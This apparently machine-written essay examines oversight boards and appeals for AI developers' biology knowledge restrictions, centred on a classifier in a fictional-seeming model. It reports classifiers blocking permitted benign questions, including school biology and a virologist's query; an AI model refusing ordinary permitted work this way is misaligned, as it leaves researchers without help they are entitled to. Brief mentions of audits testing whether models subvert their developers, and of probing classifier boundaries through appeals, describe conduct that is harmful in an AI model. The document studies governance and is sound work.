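# Independent oversight boards and appeals for AI knowledge restrictions

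## What AI developers withhold and how users can object today

Knowledge restrictions are measures AI developers use to keep their models from learning, or from telling users, certain parts of biology, chemistry and other sciences. Developers adopt them mostly to stop people from using models to build biological or chemical weapons, but most of the burden falls on scientists who study the same pathogens, toxins and molecules for ordinary reasons. An independent oversight board would be a body outside the developer that examines the rules behind these restrictions, hears appeals against them, or does both. Comparable bodies include Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the committees at research institutions that review the hazards of biological experiments. Whether something similar could work for AI models depends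 first on what developers restrict and what scientists can already do about it.

Hazard criteria are the rules for which topics, data or requests are too dangerous to allow. Some are written down, and a model or filter learns others from examples. They are hard to define because much of biology is dual-use, meaning people can use it for both beneficial work and serious harm. A false positive is a harmless document or request that the system blocks even though the criteria were not meant to cover it. A block on an honest virologist's question about growing a virus need not be a false positive, because the developer may have meant to close that topic to everyone. In that case, the virologist is objecting to the criteria, and a more accurate filter will not resolve the objection.

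### The layers of restriction

A developer can restrict knowledge at five points, from the choice of training text to the choice of customers.

The earliest way to withhold knowledge is to filter the pretraining data. The developer scores each collected document with a filter, which may be a keyword list, a small classifier or both, and removes those that score above a threshold. The keywords, the classifier's training examples and the threshold determine what counts as hazardous. Nothing in the finished model marks what was removed. A user who asks about a removed topic gets a thin or mistaken answer, but can't tell from the answer that filtering caused it, because models also answer this way about obscure topics that nobody filtered. Someone whose harmless paper was removed won't find out either, unless the developer publishes a list.

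Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer picks a body of hazardous material and adjusts the model's internal parameters until it does badly on questions about that material but still does well on others. The choice of material therefore determines what is withheld. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* mentions one public tool for this, a set of test questions designed to help models "unlearn" hazardous information. Epoch also found that AI systems had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, which suggests that the leading models it covered had kept most of the textbook knowledge, whether or not they would share it with users. To a user, successful unlearning looks the same as filtering, because in both cases the model lacks the knowledge.

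In refusal training, the developer shows the model many examples of requests to decline and requests to answer, and the model generalises from them to new requests. The criteria for refusal are therefore partly in a written guideline and partly in a boundary the model learned, which nobody wrote. A user who is refused cannot tell whether the refusal follows the developer's rule or goes beyond it.

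A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that runs beside the main model, checks requests or answers, and blocks those it classifies as hazardous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains its classifiers from what it calls a constitution, a set of rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content. To change the criteria, the company edits the rules, produces new training data from them and retrains the classifier, without having to change the main model.

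Verified access loosens restrictions for users whose identity, institution and purpose the developer has checked. What a user can access then depends on the person and their organisation as well as the topic.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set the criteria for the classifiers and access programmes they describe. Outsiders serve mainly as advisers and testers. For instance, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that OpenAI pairs biologists with people skilled at breaking AI safeguards, because most biologists have no experience of breaking safeguards and most people who do cannot judge whether a biological answer is dangerous. Such teams look for hazardous answers that get through, so they have little occasion to count the harmless questions that the safeguards wrongly stop.

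Anthropic's strongest models show how much can depend on the last two layers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards in Fable, the version for general use. The same is true of their successors. On a test of general scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. For protein design it lists only the Mythos score, 85.1%. Because both configurations contain the knowledge, Anthropic can give it to one laboratory and withhold it from another on the same day. It could not do that with knowledge it had filtered out before training, which also limits what any board could order.

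Classifier blocks are the easiest restriction to see, but their visibility depends on how the user reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the Claude apps show a notice when a classifier has diverted a request to a less capable model, and a label shows which model answered. Through the API, the interface that other software uses, a blocked request returns no answer unless the customer has set up a fallback. When Fable 5 launched, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, and people testing Fable had to search the logs to find out which answers had come from the older model.

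Even when a block is visible, the user may not be able to tell what caused it. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed, such as a passage in a paper, can trigger a block.

Outside testers get an indirect view of what developers withhold. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on biology tests because their developers have added safeguards that refuse the tasks. SecureBio can count those refusals. If a developer had filtered or unlearned the material instead, a tester would see only wrong answers and have to guess why.

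### The Fable 5 biology classifier

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated biology safeguards that it described as narrowly focused on certain tasks (Anthropic, 2025). Thirteen months later, it took a much broader approach.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. The company said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The company later said it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. This is consistent with the low average because most sessions do not involve biology.

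pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers once it emerged that Fable 5 would reroute questions in areas such as biological and chemical research. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had expected the block to frustrate legitimate biology users.

One small test from June gives an idea of how far the classifier reached. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unreviewed web report without a named author, took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Its author put each question to Fable 5 through Claude Code and to Opus 4.8 as a control. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43:

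| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The report's headline finding is that the classifier was stricter with school biology than with virology, but the difference was only four questions and could well be chance. The author also used the first 15 questions of each subject rather than a random sample, and the overall rate of 36% reflects the mix of subjects as much as the classifier. The test covers one client at one moment, and the author warns that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time. The results do support the conclusion that in June the classifier blocked at least some questions that no reasonable hazard criteria would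 target.

Anthropic gave its reasons on 7 August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could provide "significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning capabilities the actor could not find elsewhere. Beneficial and harmful biology are often hard to tell apart. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Sophisticated actors can exploit this similarity to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. As evidence that such actors exist, Anthropic cited the 2026 threat assessment in which the US Intelligence Community judged that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

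Anthropic also argued that a precise classifier takes repeated rounds of tuning, which would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Releasing the model with a crude, broad classifier let everyone outside biology use it in the meantime. Anthropic expected many false positives but accepted them because it believed misuse of such a model in biology could be catastrophic.

This argument about time justifies a broad block only while the tuning lasts. The continuing block on professional research has to rest on the uplift claim, which outsiders can check only as far as Anthropic shows them its evidence. SecureBio has seen more of that evidence than most. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's guide, quotes SecureBio as saying that Anthropic gave it an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of further material. According to the guide, SecureBio found in its own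 test that the safeguards correctly refused 94.2% of hazardous prompts. That figure does not measure how often the safeguards refuse harmless ones.

In the August announcement, Anthropic also described revising the classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution over several weeks to exempt benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the changes, generated new training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. The announcement divided requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign, and clearly benign. The classifier blocks harmful and dual-use requests by design, and as a precaution it also blocks some that are very likely benign. After the revision it blocked fewer of the very likely benign requests but still blocked dual-use ones. Outside experts therefore helped review the hazard criteria, but Anthropic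 chose them, and the announcement did not name them or report what they advised or which advice the company rejected.

Anthropic's own testing showed about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks, or switches to the weaker model, across its products. If 1,000 biology requests had triggered a fallback before the update, about 150 still would afterwards. The company gave no matching figure for how many of the requests still blocked are harmless, or for how many dangerous requests the looser classifier now misses. A particular scientist also can't infer much from the percentage, because the expected gains were uneven. Anthropic expected improvements in everyday health questions, the interpretation of lab results, education and clinical work, so a patient asking about symptoms could see nearly all the blocks disappear. A toxicologist could see no change, because virology, toxicology and molecular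 design stayed blocked. The company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic kept to this policy in later announcements. On 27 August, when it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it said that biology and chemistry researchers would have to stay with its Opus models for now. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that biology blocks were about 40% fewer than with Fable 5.1, with safeguards the company called equally robust. Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks, which Opus 5 answered instead.

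### The routes open to a blocked scientist

If Fable blocks a researcher's request, the researcher can reword it or accept the answer from Opus 5. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer a way to complain and several ways to apply for looser restrictions. The table lists the main options as the companies described them between July and November 2026.

| Route | Who can use it | Who decides | Reasons for a refusal, and appeal |
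|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "Send feedback" | Any user | Anthropic | The help article promises no reply and no ruling |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations in biomedical research, after vetting | Anthropic | The Mythos 5.2 product page mentions neither |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verifiable identity and a biology research purpose | OpenAI | The programme terms have no clause on either |
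| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions that have service agreements | OpenAI | The help article mentions neither |

Of these routes, only the feedback button lets a scientist say that a block was wrong rather than ask for an exemption. Anthropic invites users to report blocks that seem unrelated to the restricted topics, as well as legitimate work within those topics that its classifiers keep stopping. It says these reports help it narrow the safeguards, but it does not commit to reconsidering any particular block. IntuitionLabs calls the blocks "appealable", but Anthropic's help article does not use that word or describe an appeal procedure. A mistaken block can also cost the user money, because Anthropic charges for biology requests that it refuses before any output appears. It does the same in two other restricted categories, but not for cybersecurity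 requests. It explains that the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it applies.

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. In late August Anthropic said it was setting up access to Mythos-class models for these professionals in partnership with the US government, and had enrolled the first participants. In early September IntuitionLabs still described the programme as an invite-only beta. By 9 November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) linked to an application form and described the programme as recently expanded.

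Anthropic does not fully control who may use these models, so the government's role matters to applicants. Export controls applied to Mythos 5 for part of 2026, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

It is unclear from Anthropic's public descriptions whether it tells a rejected laboratory why it failed or reconsiders applications on request. By contrast, the official rules of its AI for Science programme make the judging decisions "final and binding". That programme gives out free computing credits, does not loosen any safeguard, and puts applications through a biosecurity assessment.

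Anthropic also has a commercial interest in biology, a field in which it controls access. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, confirmed in September that the company runs its own laboratory for physical experiments. Anthropic had announced in June that it would do preclinical work on neglected diseases, though a spokesperson said the laboratory was not for drug discovery specifically. There is no evidence that these plans have influenced the hazard criteria, but a biologist whom Anthropic turns away may be working on the same problems as the company.

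OpenAI's terms, set out in the 1 September version of *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, are more detailed. The applicant must have authority to act for the organisation, and the research purpose must fit the institution's mission. The form asks the organisation to vouch for its misconduct policies, its controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI may take any action it deems necessary "in its sole discretion", including suspending or ending access without a refund, and it can change the terms by posting a new version. An organisation may have ordinary contractual remedies under its wider agreement with OpenAI, but those would concern whether OpenAI had kept to the contract, which lets OpenAI decide where to draw the scientific line.

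The special access programme in the table covers OpenAI's mainline models and is for existing institutional customers, who ask their account representative for an application. OpenAI sends organisations that need its most capable biology models to a separate product, GPT-Rosalind, which has its own access route. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company weighs an institution's biosafety and security controls along with the intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block anything associated with weapons. OpenAI concedes in the same document that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

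Requirements like these shut out people who work without an institutional account. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, several self-described researchers complain that they cannot apply as individuals. Nobody has verified who they are, and people with a grievance are the most likely to post, so the thread cannot show how common the problem is. A virologist in Taiwan writes that their university has no institutional account and no budget for one, and researchers there pay for their own subscriptions. An immunology student in the United States, whose department pays for the student's personal account, proposes verifying individuals yearly through background checks, transcripts or grant numbers, and publication records.

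That proposal would address the student's problem, which is eligibility, but not the virologist's second complaint. OpenAI's safeguards had blocked a question about whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus replicates, and the virologist thinks the words "virus" and "replication" were enough to trigger the block. If so, the safeguards misclassified the question, and verifying the virologist would not stop them from blocking every unverified student who asked the same thing.

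## The argument for outside review and the objections to it

Calls for independent oversight of AI companies cover several activities, and a scientist with a complaint would get something different from each. Criteria review examines the hazard criteria themselves, before or after they take effect. An appeal is a request for someone other than the first decision-maker to reconsider a single decision. A field challenge is an appeal by a whole scientific community against a restriction on its subject. Verified access leaves the criteria unchanged but exempts approved users from part of them. A safety audit checks whether a model and its safeguards are safe enough.

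The table applies all five to one person in the same position as the virologist in Taiwan. OpenAI's safeguards blocked her enterovirus question, and her university has no institutional account.

| Function | What it examines | What she could gain | What she would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria review | The rules, training examples and thresholds | A narrower rule for everyone, if the present rule covers her question | An answer this week |
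| Appeal | The block on her question | An answer, and perhaps a reason for the block | Protection from the next block |
| Field challenge | The restriction on virology as a whole | A change she did not have to win alone | A ruling on her own question |
| Verified access | Her identity, institution and purpose | Looser safeguards for all her work | A way to apply without an institutional account |
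| Safety audit | Dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards | At most, a published count of wrongly blocked questions | Any way to bring a complaint |

Which of these would help depends on why the safeguards blocked the question. If the classifier misclassified it, a reviewer could order an answer, but the classifier would probably block similar questions until OpenAI retrained it. If OpenAI meant to close the topic to unverified users, a reviewer applying OpenAI's rules would have to uphold the block, and only a change to those rules would help. The virologist cannot tell which happened, so a body that could review only the decision or only the rules might be unable to help her.

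Meta's Oversight Board first asks whether Meta's decision about a post followed the company's published rules, and then whether those rules comply with international human rights law, as Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discuss in the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* Meta must follow the Board's ruling on the post. It must also respond to the Board's recommendations about the rules, but need not follow them.

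AI companies have been most willing to accept safety audits, which would help the virologist least. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking all frontier developers to let outside evaluators examine their models, serious incidents and safeguard practices. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes some of the terms. One assessor, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that models have not attempted it during internal use. None of the four claims concerns harmless questions that the safeguards block. A developer could ask an auditor to count those questions too, but an auditor who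 finds dangerous answers getting through will recommend tighter safeguards, which could leave the virologist worse off.

The case for giving her something more rests on four premises:

1. Knowledge restrictions materially affect people who had no say in them.
2. The developer owes such people reasons, and a second look by someone who did not make the decision.
3. An outside body can provide both without spreading hazardous knowledge.
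4. No public authority now does this adequately.

If all four hold, there is a good case for an outside body. They leave open who should found it and whether its rulings should bind the developer.

### How much the restrictions cost people

Few of the people affected by knowledge restrictions helped to write them. Anthropic consulted outside experts when it revised the Fable 5 classifier, but it chose them itself. Kevin Frazier, who teaches AI law at the University of Texas, says that the people who drafted OpenAI's and Anthropic's general rules for model behaviour admit that a fairly insular group did the work in an ad hoc way. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) makes the much broader claim that a few private firms are effectively writing the rules for a system through which citizens read, deliberate and decide. The case for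 reviewing hazard criteria needs only the narrower point that biologists bear most of the burden of rules made by companies in which they have no vote.

It is harder to establish whether that harm is significant. One objection with some merit is that a blocked user can switch to another model or read the literature. Opus 5 answers the biology questions that Fable 5.2 blocks, so many researchers lose only the difference in quality between the two models. The public evidence of harm consists mainly of user complaints and one small test using exam questions, neither of which measures lost research.

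However, Anthropic's justification for the block weakens the objection. Anthropic says Fable could give attackers help they could not find elsewhere. If the literature and weaker models were good substitutes, the restriction would protect against very little. Attackers and researchers don't have exactly the same needs, because a novice attacker could gain a great deal from step-by-step help that an experienced virologist would not need. But Anthropic also says it is worried about sophisticated actors, and what would help a trained attacker would often help a trained researcher too.

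Switching also requires the user to notice the restriction, and she usually can't if the developer has removed the material through filtering or unlearning. If several developers restrict the same topic, she will run into the same restriction elsewhere. So the premise holds, but at present only for a fairly small group of people, and nobody has measured well to what degree. It will become more important if laboratories start to depend on the strongest models.

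### Whether the developer owes reasons and a second look

Health insurers faced a similar question when they refused to pay for treatments. In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test for such refusals, which they called accountability for reasonableness. They started from the observation that reasonable people disagree about how to share out limited care, and that no agreed principle settles every case. An insurer therefore cannot justify a refusal just by claiming to have the right principle, and has to show that it reached the decision fairly. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions:

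- **Publicity:** the insurer makes its decisions, and the reasons for them, open to the public.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' varied needs with limited resources.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge decisions, and the insurer revises its policies when new evidence or arguments appear.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or public regulation ensures that the insurer meets the other conditions.

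Hazard criteria raise the same kind of disagreement. A virologist and a biosecurity specialist may agree on every fact about a growth protocol and still disagree about how much risk the research justifies.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 meets parts of the test. It has announced which subjects its biology classifier covers and why. Preventing biological attacks is clearly a relevant reason. Its other reason, avoiding a delay to the launch, is more open to dispute, because the burden fell on biologists while other users got the model sooner. A fair-minded biologist might accept that for a summer, but probably not permanently. Anthropic has also revised the criteria, but it offers no appeal, and no outside party ensures that it keeps to any of this.

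The comparison with insurers fails in one important respect, because a developer that publishes the exact boundary of its classifier may help people get around it and cause harm. Insurers don't create this risk when they publish their grounds for refusing a drug. Developers therefore can't be expected to publish their hazard criteria in full, and any reviewer would have to judge how much they can safely disclose.

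Daniels and Sabin's conditions also do not strictly require an outside reviewer. An insurer could run its own appeals panel if some form of regulation kept the panel honest. The argument for an outsider therefore needs further support, and the legal scholar Abiri provides some in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026). He argues that people should be able to get a "credible second look", meaning accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. He draws on research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority explains them in terms they can understand. This research does not establish what a company owes people, but it does give the developer a practical reason to offer review, since a scientist who considers the criteria arbitrary has less reason to cooperate with them.

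Suzanne Nossel, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, argues in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that users need notice and an explanation when a decision materially affects them, and ways to contest "unexplained refusals or patterns of error". She also wants Claude to be able to explain whether a limited answer was the least restrictive option available. Her example is a political question, but the same standard would suit the virologist's case, where the safeguards could perhaps have blocked one dangerous detail and allowed the rest of the answer.

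A company can reply that it is entitled to choose what its product says, just as a textbook publisher owes no hearing to a reader who wanted another chapter. Character.AI has made a legal argument of this kind. Carozza and Nossel (2025) note in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that the company invoked the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, against claims by the family of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot.

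A free-speech defence may limit what a government can force a developer to publish. It isn't an argument against a board the developer sets up voluntarily, and it doesn't settle what the developer owes people beyond its legal duties. The insurers Daniels and Sabin wrote about included private companies. They had a duty to explain refusals because of how a refusal affected a patient, who could hardly change insurers after falling ill.

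The company's reply is most persuasive for the many blocked scientists whose stakes are lower than those of a patient who may die if refused treatment. A virologist whose question is refused usually loses time or gets a weaker answer, so a hearing for every refusal would be disproportionate. Where a developer cannot explain every decision, Abiri suggests that it publish stable principles for the system as a whole, write short letters giving reasons when the consequences are significant, and provide a predictable channel for a second look. Under this approach, a virologist whose project has stalled for a month would have a claim to a written answer, but a student whose homework question was refused once would not.

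### Whether outsiders can judge without spreading the hazard

Someone reviewing hazard criteria has to understand why a topic is dangerous, and many of the people with that knowledge work for developers or governments. A board of lawyers and public figures might overturn a security judgement without understanding the reasons for it. Frazier raised a version of this concern with Yoshino, saying that it is often easy to decide whether a hateful post breaks Meta's rules, but that the larger decisions about AI need expertise, time and resources that few bodies have.

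A board can also do far more harm by wrongly lifting a block, which may help someone make a weapon, than by wrongly upholding one, which loses a researcher some work. Nearly everyone who appeals will have suffered from too much blocking, so a board that hears only from them could drift towards loosening the rules.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the history of the early nuclear weapons complex, biotechnology and polygraph testing to argue that self-policing by technical experts is never enough. If that is right, developers should not review themselves, but it does not follow that amateurs can judge biological risk. A better answer to the objection that outside reviewers would be amateurs is that a panel could consist of virologists, toxicologists and biosecurity specialists who do not work for the developer. Expertise in AI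 security alone would not be enough, which is why OpenAI pairs its safeguard testers with biologists.

Specialists on a panel would still need to see sensitive material, and developers have begun to show such material to outsiders, as Anthropic did with SecureBio. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

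Technical methods can also hide an evaluator's questions from the developer. They are less mature, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used GPT-2, a small, old model, in place of a frontier model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a confidential biosecurity test.

All of these arrangements involve a few vetted specialists. An appeals body would also take complaints from strangers and explain its rulings to them, so someone planning an attack could file appeals to learn where the boundary lies. The body could reduce this risk by ruling on classes of questions instead of exact wordings, and by hearing only people who identify themselves. The remaining risk depends on the kind of block. A ruling that the virologist's question was harmless would reveal little beyond the question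 she already had, but a ruling on why a particular step in growing a virus must stay blocked could reveal a great deal. Developers can therefore allow outside appeals of false positives at low risk. Appeals are much less clearly safe for dual-use topics, which Anthropic blocks on purpose, and there it might be wiser for a board to recommend changes than to order them.

### Whether a private body can stand in for a public one

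Public authorities have so far treated frontier models mainly as security problems. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of these models and relies instead on emergency export controls and private pressure. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could no longer provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person without a licence. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June. Rasser writes about how governments judge risk and doesn't discuss complaints from scientists, but a government that lacks an orderly process for restricting models probably also lacks one for hearing that a restriction goes too far.

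Newer oversight plans also focus on safety. In August the White House was reportedly reviewing a regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. In late September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. According to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026), its main terms are committees within or alongside each company's board, outside auditors, and particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats. The article mentions no procedure for users who think a safeguard goes too far.

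Critics of private boards can accept all this and still reject the conclusion. Abiri argues that a company's procedures can make its use of power less arbitrary but cannot justify its having that power in the first place. He thinks this justification requires a political community to authorise the rules, for instance through binding law or joint regulation by public bodies and companies. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law article, similarly criticises Meta's Board as "a made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator". The Board's decisions technically bind no one in law, and no state has given it a mandate to interpret human rights law.

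On this view, a company-made board may be harmful as well as inadequate, because it gives the company credibility it has not earned. This worry predates the Board. In *Free Press Comment on Facebook Oversight Board Proposal* (2019), Laroia and Scurato set out the advocacy group Free Press's call for Facebook to shelve the plan. In February 2025, after Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without the Board's input, a coalition of civil society groups urged the Board's members to resign together. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, the coalition wrote that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight".

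Yoshino says he worried before joining that he would become a "heat shield" for Meta. He now says he has seen no evidence that the Board has protected the company from regulation or slowed the European Union's Digital Services Act, and that the fair comparison is between having the Board and having nothing. He is defending his own institution, and it would be hard to show what legislators would have done without it. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside the company, says that senior Meta staff who once opposed the Board came to like it, partly because it does difficult thinking for the policy team. Her account suggests that the Board's advice is useful, but it also gives critics some reason to question how much the Board challenges the company.

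The demand for public authority is hard to meet when users live all over the world. A US regulator could claim to act for American scientists, but the virologist in Taiwan has no vote in the United States. A private board with members from many countries would not represent her democratically either, but it could hear her case. The objection therefore supports treating a private board as a supplement to law, with a remit that legislators can later take over or replace. It gives less support to leaving the virologist without any review until legislators act.

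### Proposals from members of Meta's Oversight Board

The idea of a board for AI companies predates the current debate. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett examined how companies could design one to reduce risks from AI, and cited Meta's Board as an existing example. Since late 2025, members of that Board have published their own proposals. They write about AI companies in general and draw their examples mostly from speech, mental health and public safety, so applying their ideas to restrictions on science requires some extrapolation.

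Carozza and Nossel made an early version of the case in December 2025. They wanted chatbot users to be able to object to content they believe is false, defamatory or harmful, receive a reply, and reach a human in cases of severe harm. Their proposal would cover bad answers but not refusals to answer. Nossel extended the case to refusals in early 2026, in her response to the constitution Anthropic had published for Claude, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for its classifier rules, which are separate. Nossel found that Claude's constitution gave users no rights, appeals or remedies, and proposed adding a bill of rights and an independent oversight mechanism. She conceded that her own Board is imperfect and that its powers are "sharply limited".

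Yoshino and Lemos (2026) published the fullest design on 7 July, in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They were answering a post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for both legislation and stronger self-governance by the industry. They argue that effective oversight has at least three components. The overseers must be independent and representative, with the power to make decisions that bind the company and to control their own membership. They must apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. The public must be able to see what the overseers decide, how they decide it and how the company responds.

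Yoshino and Lemos derive minimum requirements from these: irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms with removal only for cause, global representation, published decisions with reasons, a defined but adaptable remit, and a clear line between binding decisions and advice. The company would have to respond publicly to both the decisions and the advice. They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board of directors. They call the trust innovative but opaque, because its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep powers to override it. They support their own model by citing more than 200 decisions binding on Meta and, by the Board's count, the full or partial adoption of about 75% of its recommendations.

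Their second component is the hardest to apply to hazard criteria. For speech cases, the Board relies on international human rights law, which requires, among other things, that a restriction be necessary and proportionate. A board could apply the same test to a block on virology, but the result would depend on how much a particular explanation helps someone build a weapon and how much research the block prevents. Human rights law does not provide an estimate of either, so reviewers would need biological evidence and a standard for weighing it. The developer currently holds much of that evidence.

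Binding decisions would also accomplish less for an AI developer than they do for Meta. Meta can resolve a case by restoring the deleted post. A developer could answer the virologist's question, but that would not correct the classifier or restore knowledge filtered out before training. Yoshino says that before joining the Board he cared most about whether its rulings were binding, but he now thinks its recommendations have had more effect because they address how the errors arise.

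A founding member of the Board makes a related case in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a 2026 essay in Just Security. It proposes a "third way" between corporate self-regulation and state enforcement, made up of oversight boards, watchdog groups, academic laboratories and councils of users. Its most useful point for hazard criteria is that an oversight body must be able to give guidance before harm occurs, because one that only answers individual cases is too slow for AI. For Fable 5, that would have meant showing the broad biology block to outside reviewers before launch, when they could have asked how long it would last.

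Nossel returned to the subject on 15 September in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), drawing on her experience at Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. On 1 October, the Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

The Board has an interest in the outcome because it is looking for work beyond Meta. In *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, the Oversight Board urged all platforms to accept some form of outside scrutiny. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* relays an April report by the technology site Engadget. According to that report, Meta's investment in the Board was shrinking and the Board had taken steps towards working with other companies, but Meta had so far declined to move the process forward.

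In July the Oversight Board published its first research on AI models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). The Board asked ten models to produce material criticizing different governments. On average, they refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. The models often cited the restrictive laws as a reason to refuse, even though the Board sent the requests from Australia, where those laws do not apply. An outside reviewer could use the same method in biology by sending models questions that differ only in, say, the name of the virus. This would reveal uneven blocking without any help from the developer, but not whether the developer had a good reason for the difference.

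Yoshino says he and his colleagues asked several technology firms to join the Board, but one after another turned them down. He gives three reasons: the firms saw the Board as belonging to Meta and worried about confidentiality, they did not want to give a competitor the credit, and they could read the Board's published decisions for free. Platforms that had considered boards of their own gave Klonick another explanation, that their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino would now prefer that many companies pay into the system from the start and that more than one body share the work. A board for a single developer would also be awkward for virologists, who might have to argue the same case at every company that blocks their subject.

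AI companies have said little publicly in response. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported in July that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board. An unnamed source quoted in AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, a repost of the April report, said that some AI companies had privately signalled they would be open to it. No developer is known to have replied publicly to the October letter. Yoshino expects that changing this will take a crisis as large as those that led Meta to create its Board. The backlash over Fable 5 was much smaller, and Anthropic handled it by revising the classifier itself.

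## Who appoints, pays and informs the reviewers

A reviewer is independent if it can reach and publish conclusions that its sponsor dislikes, and the sponsor cannot stop or punish the reviewer for doing so. The sponsor is the company that sets up a review body, pays for it and answers to it. The outside experts Anthropic consulted about its biology classifier may have been frank, but Anthropic chose them and could have stopped consulting them at any time.

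Independence in this sense has four parts:

- Appointment and removal: someone other than the sponsor chooses the reviewers, and the sponsor cannot dismiss them over a decision.
- Secure money: the reviewers can pay for their work even if the sponsor stops contributing.
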